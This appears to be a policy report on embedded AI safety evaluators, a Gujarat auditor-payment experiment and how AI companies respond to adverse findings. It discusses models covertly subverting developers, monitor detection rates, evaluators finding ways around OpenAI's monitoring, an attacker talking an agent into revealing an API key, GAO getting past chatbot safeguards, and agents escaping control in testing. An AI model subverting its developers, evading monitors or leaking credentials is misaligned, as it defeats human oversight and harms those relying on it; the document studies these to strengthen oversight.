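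METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter. It is also considerably better than the company approval METR had to accept for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does better on the second condition because it has brought in four organisations with different skills, but it gives each a narrow assignment.

The accord's promise about the board is weaker than it looks in the table, because a board committee may receive a report weeks after an evaluator finds something alarming, with a covering note from management. The letter would let the evaluator call a director the same day.

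### Apollo's assignment at OpenAI

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 500 person-days, against 18 for the on-site investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

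- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will report on training incentives first, and then on the other claims together. To assess the training claim, it can read relevant code and datasets, look at the model's reasoning and rewards in selected training runs, and send questions to intermediate checkpoints. A reward for concealing a failed task would count against the claim even if the finished model behaved perfectly.

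The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Suppose a model makes three attempts at subversion, and monitors have a 90% chance of catching each one independently. All three would go undetected only once in a thousand cases. If the chance were 30%, that would happen about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). A clean record of internal use would be strong evidence in the first case and weak in the second, so it makes sense for Apollo to report on the two claims together.

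OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential material from the published reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it.

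A separate rule covers conversations with employees. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that the team noticed that training was rewarding concealment and continued anyway. If Apollo finds the decision in the training records, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the only evidence is the conversation, Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the assessment, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

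There is a good reason for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it lets the company decide whether to confirm the facts most likely to embarrass it, which are often facts that nobody wrote down. Apollo has the right to report a refusal, which warns readers, but the warning would be more useful if they could also see how many attestations Apollo requested and how many it received.

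### OpenAI's other three agreements

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read monitoring records. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is smaller. METR and OpenAI also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope by November.

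Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which removes some of the evidence that embedding evaluators was meant to provide. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also mentions a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

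Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but says they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, can talk to only a limited number of people, and stay only a short time. His most serious criticism is that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up for early 2027 that would come closer to such a check, because Transluce would get information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI calls the current agreements a first phase.

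### Whether evaluators go native

Embedded evaluators share an office with the people they check, so they face the same temptation to be lenient as auditors who keep a client for years. Apollo Research's published rules bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This kind of rule works for financial conflicts of interest, but it doesn't prevent bias that comes from friendship.

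Anthropic defends embedding by comparing it to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an authority that can punish it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics see the same conflicts of interest as in accounting and think only state regulation would solve them.

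The letter's second condition partly addresses this problem, because an evaluator who has grown too comfortable is easier to spot if another organisation has seen the same evidence and can publish its disagreement. Short stays also help, but evaluators need time to learn how a company works. Anthropic's security rules may make the problem slightly worse. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, so fewer colleagues can tell the team that it has grown too close to the company.

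Some evidence suggests that evaluators working on site can still deliver bad news. In a trial before the September pledges, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found several ways around its monitoring. However, a company usually wants to hear about technical faults that it can patch. Reporting that a senior manager had ignored a safety rule would be a harder test of independence, and no embedded evaluator appears to have published such a finding.

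### Trade secrets that matter for safety

Both Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because the few organisations able to do this work tend to do it for several developers. Measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Employees might speak less frankly to an evaluator when a company observer is in the room.

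The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Model architecture, the design of the network, is off limits to METR's team at Anthropic. But METR's main argument in May, that agents could not plan a complicated plot without writing down their reasoning, depends on architecture. A new design that let a model reason at length without writing anything down would undermine that argument. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, but the company still decides whether they do.

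A company about to sell shares also has a financial reason to describe awkward facts as commercially sensitive. The redactions in METR's November review of Anthropic showed how much even a legitimate claim of secrecy can remove. Anthropic has fixed the categories for redaction in advance, which makes it harder to invent a reason after seeing the report. METR's right to object publicly discourages the company from overusing them. A neutral party, such as a regulator or an agreed arbitrator, could read a disputed passage and decide, but none of the agreements is known to include one.

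### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture should not have the job under the letter's first condition, because a damaging report on Claude could hurt its sales. In 2025 it formed a multiyear partnership with Anthropic to bring AI to other companies, which planned to train 30,000 people on Claude. In March 2026 it launched a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* adds that Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double over the coming year.

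Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Experimental evidence from another industry suggests that direct payment makes auditors more lenient. Anthropic justified the arrangement by citing the urgency of the work and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

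The best argument for Accenture is scale. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, while METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments. Non-profits could not quickly supply large evaluation teams to every developer. Accenture is also big enough that the evaluation fees are probably a small share of its income, but it still has an interest in selling Claude. It could provide staff for routine testing while an organisation with no stake in Claude's sales reviews the work and writes the conclusions.

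METR takes no money from AI companies, but The Straits Times reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still doubt its independence and point to its connections with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. Personal links are common in a small field, and disclosing them at least lets readers judge for themselves.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. According to Mowshowitz, the three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

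All three researchers say the November agreements do not honour Altman's pledge, and that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

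People who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly, and a company has to be able to discipline staff who leak. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. But the researchers' complaint about access does not depend on who was right about the dismissals, because the published terms confirm that access is selective.

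Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff from speaking openly to Apollo or METR. The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. The companies could easily promise in writing that nobody will be punished for answering an evaluator's questions. That promise would matter most at OpenAI, which already chooses who answers them.

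### METR's stolen key

Every outsider with deep access gives attackers another way in. METR, which holds confidential information from several developers, had two security incidents in 2026 and published an account of both in August.

In the first, a researcher had put an AI agent on a publicly reachable website. METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching lists of newly registered sites for AI-related terms. The attacker persuaded the agent to reveal an API key, a password that gives software access to a developer's models, and used it for three weeks, at an average loss of nearly $29,000 a day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, nobody noticed because METR's researchers routinely generate so much model traffic that the theft looked like ordinary work.

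The key worked only for public models. METR (2026) reports that it found nothing else compromised and that an outside security consultant checked this finding. In early May, a tip-off alerted METR to a sustained campaign against it, in which attackers scanned its newly deployed services and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

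METR already had sensible controls. In February, METR (2026) described a system that restricts most services to approved devices and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. One researcher's side project left the stolen key outside such controls, and METR then tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside devices. Even a well-run evaluator can make this kind of mistake, and the consequences would be much worse if the credential gave access to an unreleased model.

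Working on the developer's premises reduces this danger because the secrets stay on the developer's machines. During the summer trial at OpenAI, the evaluators used company devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them. But a company that owns the laptop can presumably see what an evaluator searches for, and so learn where an investigation is heading before the evaluator is ready to ask questions. An agreement could forbid the company's managers from looking at logs of these searches except after a suspected breach.

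### Findings by early December

The summer trial has produced the most informative public result so far. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, so both companies had some experience of embedding outside evaluators before their chief executives promised it.

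METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, includes no report labelled as the work of its team inside Anthropic. The last entry, the review of Anthropic's research automation, used internal data and staff interviews from a period that overlapped with the team's first two weeks. Apollo has not said when its four months begin. If Apollo and Transluce both started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in the last days of December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

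## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment in Gujarat

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and California's new laws let companies choose and pay their own auditors. It is hard to tell from AI cases how much these arrangements distort the findings, because nobody knows what a different auditor would have reported about the same system. Economists have measured the effect in audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers changed the terms for some auditors and sent independent teams to repeat the measurements.

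### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit conflicts of interest, the court required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

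Judging by audit prices, these safeguards seem to have done little. Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

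### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reformed system had four new features:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
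- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study.
- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

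Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest results are for particles in chimney smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% over it. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

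The most plausible explanation for the bunching just below the limit is that auditors made up numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. They also reported fewer very clean plants than the colleges found, probably because making up a reading just below the limit cost less than taking one. There are innocent reasons why readings might bunch there. A plant that has to pay for filters may clean its smoke only as much as the law requires, or regulators may have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. But the repeat measurements would then have bunched in the same place, and they were widely spread. Real emissions also vary from day to day, so even a plant aiming for the limit would often miss it.

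The pattern holds less dramatically across all eight air and water pollutants in the comparison. These percentages follow from the paper's regression estimates:

| Share of readings | Ordinary system: auditors | Ordinary system: repeat checks | Reformed system: auditors | Reformed system: repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

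Auditors in the ordinary system overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The reforms cut this to about 5 points. Some false reporting evidently continued, since the reformed auditors still reported twice as many narrow passes as the colleges did.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other. The improvement therefore did not depend on more honest firms joining the scheme. This is a reason to be cautious about defending an AI evaluator on its reputation, since its terms of work may matter more.

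Even with the reforms, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, although the penalty could be closure. The researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants. Plants that did not file usually claimed that the requirement did not apply to them, and employers in New York can avoid the city's hiring audits in a similar way.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation is the typical spread of readings). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

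This result is less secure than the one about false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, which fits the way the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. More accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up mainly when the regulator was likely to act on them.

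Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI auditing can learn from other industries, cites the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them. That is true, but the pool might have achieved little without the other changes.

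The changes probably depended on one another. If a pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors could attract work by being lenient. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old prices, they would not have enough money to take the samples. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or take a bribe from the plant.

When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. This probably reflects the new incentive, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because nobody randomised the start date, and something else may have changed at the same time.

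An Italian reform comes closer to testing random assignment by itself. Since 2012, municipalities that used to choose their own financial auditors have had them assigned by lot. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, especially where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture by the mayor. In *Auditors conflict of interest*, Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) found that reported surpluses got worse. They think the accounts had become more truthful, and base this partly on a decline in some statistical signs of fraud in places with low social capital.

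Both studies suggest that random assignment matters, but they differ on whether it raises or lowers surpluses. A reported surplus can fall because a town has less money or because its auditor has stopped overlooking false entries. In Gujarat, repeat measurements let the researchers distinguish a change in pollution from a change in reporting.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms needed the High Court's permission and did not start until 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee.

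The board did not adopt the independent repeat measurements. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the trial, officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves in 2019. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. This partial version leaves out the change most likely to expose an auditor who accepted a bribe, and neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports a test of whether it works as well as the full package.

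Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but changed nothing. In August 2025, the national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that call for random assignment of environmental auditors across India. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their provisions on auditors' duties, assignment and fees do not call for routine repeat measurements. The rules also mention audits that a project's own developer assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply.

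### Choosing and paying AI auditors

The payment rule is probably the easiest to copy for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a November proposal, would have AI companies pay into a protected, independently managed fund. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and companies could not choose their evaluators or influence the results. The proposal follows the model of American drug regulation, in which companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. Raji and colleagues also recommend a central fund or a regulator that picks the auditor, with an oversight board that can discipline auditors who break the rules.

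METR is already funded by donations instead of by the companies it assesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose whether to let it in. Random assignment would remove that choice, but it is harder to copy than the change in funding because it needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, all certified to take the same kinds of samples. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise. A lottery might assign experts on deception to judge a biological risk, or leave only one candidate after excluding those with conflicts of interest. Expertise also mattered in Italy, where Vannutelli found larger improvements with more expert auditors.

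A public body could appoint a suitable evaluator without a lottery. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that appointment reduces conflicts of interest but adds bureaucracy, and that private auditors may get less access than a government body would. An appointing official could also favour certain evaluators, which Gujarat's software prevents. A lottery among the two or three organisations qualified for a job would be a reasonable compromise. Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than one year where an auditor has to learn a complex client's accounts.

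None of this would help much if the auditor also wanted to sell the company something else. Raji and colleagues cite a study of private car-testing stations in which those with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that failed emissions standards. Even if a pool paid Accenture for its evaluation of Claude, Accenture would still have Claude-based products to sell.

### When there is no number to re-measure

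A second team can repeat an AI test if the developer has saved the exact model, its settings and the questions, and if both teams use the same scoring rules. In Gujarat the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures, whereas METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. Two honest teams could disagree widely if they counted it differently.

Bunching would also be harder to detect because a developer releases only a few frontier models a year. Hundreds of scores just below a company's danger threshold would be suspicious, but a single score there wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated the result.

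Many conclusions about AI safety depend on a series of judgements rather than a single measurement. So do audits of carbon offsets, which are credits that companies buy to compensate for their emissions. Cynthia Giles, a former adviser to the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay that she had counted over 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that she and the law professor Cary Coglianese conclude that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit cannot vouch for offset projects.

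The researchers' evidence does not show how often the auditors are wrong. Verra, which registered the projects, fairly objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers selected, out of 2,485 projects, 95 already known to overstate their credits. In Gujarat, the colleges checked a random sample, so their results did give an error rate.

Reviewers can still check judgements by going through the same records to see whether they reach the same conclusion. Raji and colleagues cite some evidence that this helps. A study of financial auditors, whose work also involves a lot of judgement, found that firms an American oversight board could inspect did better audits than firms it could not. But agreement between two AI safety teams would show only that the judgement is repeatable, since both could share a mistaken assumption. Paying auditors for agreement would be worse, because it would reward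 them for guessing what the second team will say.

Planting faults could give a regulator a known answer to check auditors' reports against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would be awkward in a chemical plant but fairly practical with software. A regulator could have a developer train a model to conceal its errors, or insert a false approval into a copy of the release records, and count how many of the planted faults each auditor finds. An auditor that found them all could still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

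The Gujarat design could be tried on AI even with few developers, by randomising claims instead of companies. For example, five developers could each make 20 claims that a second team is able to check. Auditors chosen by the developers would examine a random half of each developer's claims, auditors appointed from outside would examine the rest, and the second team would recheck all 100. If the developers' auditors wrongly approved 29% of claims and the outside auditors 5%, matching the rates of overstatement in Gujarat, the trial would detect the difference about nine times in ten. This assumes the claims are independent. Claims from one developer probably would not be, so a real trial would need more of them.

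## What companies and governments do with adverse findings

In Gujarat, more accurate audits led to cleaner plants mainly where the regulator was likely to act on a bad report. Outside evaluators of AI models can also publish bad reports, but usually nobody has to act on them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for public evidence of what happened after such reports. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler wrote the study, which the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School published on 18 November 2026.

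### From 1,120 findings to 25 documented responses

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and narrowed them down:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, pointing to a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
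| Of those, findings that met criteria for significant risk set in advance | 179 |
| Of those, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

That leaves 25 findings, or 14%, with a documented response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers also found effects on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. For most of that period, few governments had the power to do more, because California's SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date only from 2026.

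Suppose an evaluator shows that a model will help users forge identity documents, and the company then blocks such requests. The finding has a documented response if the company writes that it added the block because of the evaluator's report, but not if it announces only "improved safeguards".

Real replies are often harder to classify. On the day the study appeared, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards in under 12 hours of testing. They obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack with an explosive device or on the electrical grid.

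These tests fall outside the period the study covered, but the companies' replies illustrate its definition. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, Google pointed to ongoing improvements in its safeguards, which is too general to count. Anthropic and SpaceXAI described protections they had added since the tests, which would count only if the companies tied a particular protection to the GAO's findings. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. This reply specifically addresses the GAO's work, but it describes a test result rather than a mitigation, and nobody outside OpenAI has verified it.

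Two of the companies had also removed parts of the investigators' chat histories. The GAO could not tell whether they had done this for safety or by mistake. Outsiders who can see a company's action may still need an explanation to understand it.

In October, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that two outside groups, METR and Redwood, found in its monitoring. This comes closer to a documented response, but the public summary is so broad that readers would struggle to match each fix to a weakness.

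### Fixes that nobody announced

The 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored 86% of the significant findings. Let *f* be the share of findings that companies fixed, and *d* the share of those fixes that they announced and credited. The study measured the product of the two:

*f* × *d* = 25 ÷ 179 = 14%

Companies announced fixes for 14% of the problems, but they could have fixed anywhere from 14%, if they announced every fix, to all of them, if they announced about one fix in seven. The researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, and these data don't support a stronger conclusion.

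The true rate of fixing is probably well above 14%. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems found in government testing before launch, but such a fix counts in the study only if the company itself made it public and gave credit. Companies had less than three months to respond to a finding from late August 2026 before the study appeared. They may also stay quiet about a fix because the details would help an attacker. However, some of the 25 documented fixes may not have worked.

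In some cases the right response may be to do nothing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to show that test results reveal much outside the test's specific settings. A company might reasonably decide that a problem would not arise in ordinary use, but it could publish its reasoning so that the evaluator could reply.

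The researchers also decided what counted as significant, specific and proportionate, and Casper had already co-written the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for more outside auditing. But the team set its risk criteria in advance and took its definition of a hazard from the developers' own frameworks, which limits how much his views could affect the result. Coding errors would also have to be very common to reverse the finding. If the team had wrongly rejected a third of the 154 cases, the share without a response would still be about 57%.

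Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks, which is a drawback of relying on them. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded AI companies for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel accused companies of "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If a company raises the level of risk that its framework treats as dangerous, a test result that would have counted as adverse last year may no longer do so.

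An unannounced fix protects users as well as an announced one, but people outside the company can't tell whether the problem was fixed. A hospital that reads that a model gave dangerous medical advice doesn't know whether to stop using the model. The evaluator doesn't know whether to pay for a second test, and developers whose models have the same weakness don't learn what worked. A regulator can't distinguish a company that fixes problems quickly from one that waits for them to be forgotten. In Bovens's terms, even a company that acted well has not accounted for its conduct.

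Secrecy about security does not require complete silence. A developer can say that it has fixed a particular finding, and when, without saying how.

### What other industries add

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms like those in other sectors could make AI companies' responses more consistent. These mechanisms would cover access for the evaluator, a response from the company, a remedy, verification of the remedy, and follow-up.

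Waymo's recall over school buses shows the value of the later steps. It would have looked like a success if the federal regulator had not opened an inquiry into whether the software update worked. By contrast, no law required anyone to verify OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring.

A duty to respond would also need a deadline, but a single deadline would suit AI badly because a developer can add a filter within days, while retraining a model may take months. A more practical rule would require a written reply soon after the finding and let the company propose a date for the remedy, which the overseer could reject. The company could also use the reply to dispute the finding. The GAO's report already works somewhat like this, since it includes the companies' objections and the GAO's answers. Anthropic, for instance, questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over ordinary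 internet searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

Evaluators have little power to impose such a procedure. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between them and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules. Evaluators also depend on those companies for access, so a government would probably have to require the procedure.

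### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting them against theft. Apple joined in 2024. To assess whether the companies kept their promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on information they had published themselves by the end of 2024.

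Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the disagreements. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no adequate document, although only one of the eight commitments promised any public reporting. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise in private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it fair to judge such public promises on public evidence. Some of their other choices favoured the companies. For example, companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on watermarking, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. The overall average of 53% could thus be higher or lower than the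 share of promises the companies kept.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Eleven scored zero on all three indicators, and none scored more than two out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits those scores. Companies have a good reason to keep security details private, so low scores are least informative about their practices in this area. Still, for each indicator, at least one company's public documents were enough to meet it, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

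The two studies asked different questions, but in both cases the researchers had to search websites and interpret gaps because nobody had arranged for companies to report what they had done. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and suggest that companies publish a report six months after making them. For the White House accord of September 2026, that report would be due at the end of March 2027, but the accord's four layers of checking do not include one.

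### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Some government bodies can compel companies to provide information. One is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. In January 2024, as part of an inquiry into competition, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their AI investments and partnerships within 45 days.

The FTC's current inquiry deals with safety more directly. On 14 October 2026 the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*, each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on recent incidents in which the companies' agents had entered corporate and government systems without authorisation. The agency also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues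 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the agency planned to subpoena outside organisations later. Axios reported later in October that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

The agency requested marketing materials because it is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and the materials let it compare what a company told customers about safety with what the company's staff knew. Its authority is less clear over a company that builds a dangerous model and describes it honestly. The agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more, so for now the public learns very little of what the government finds.

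### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's case is more public. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state argues that this broke California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large.

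The investigation has already added to the public record. According to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an account of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The two counts may also use different definitions, and the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. Even so, no outside evaluator had published the larger number.

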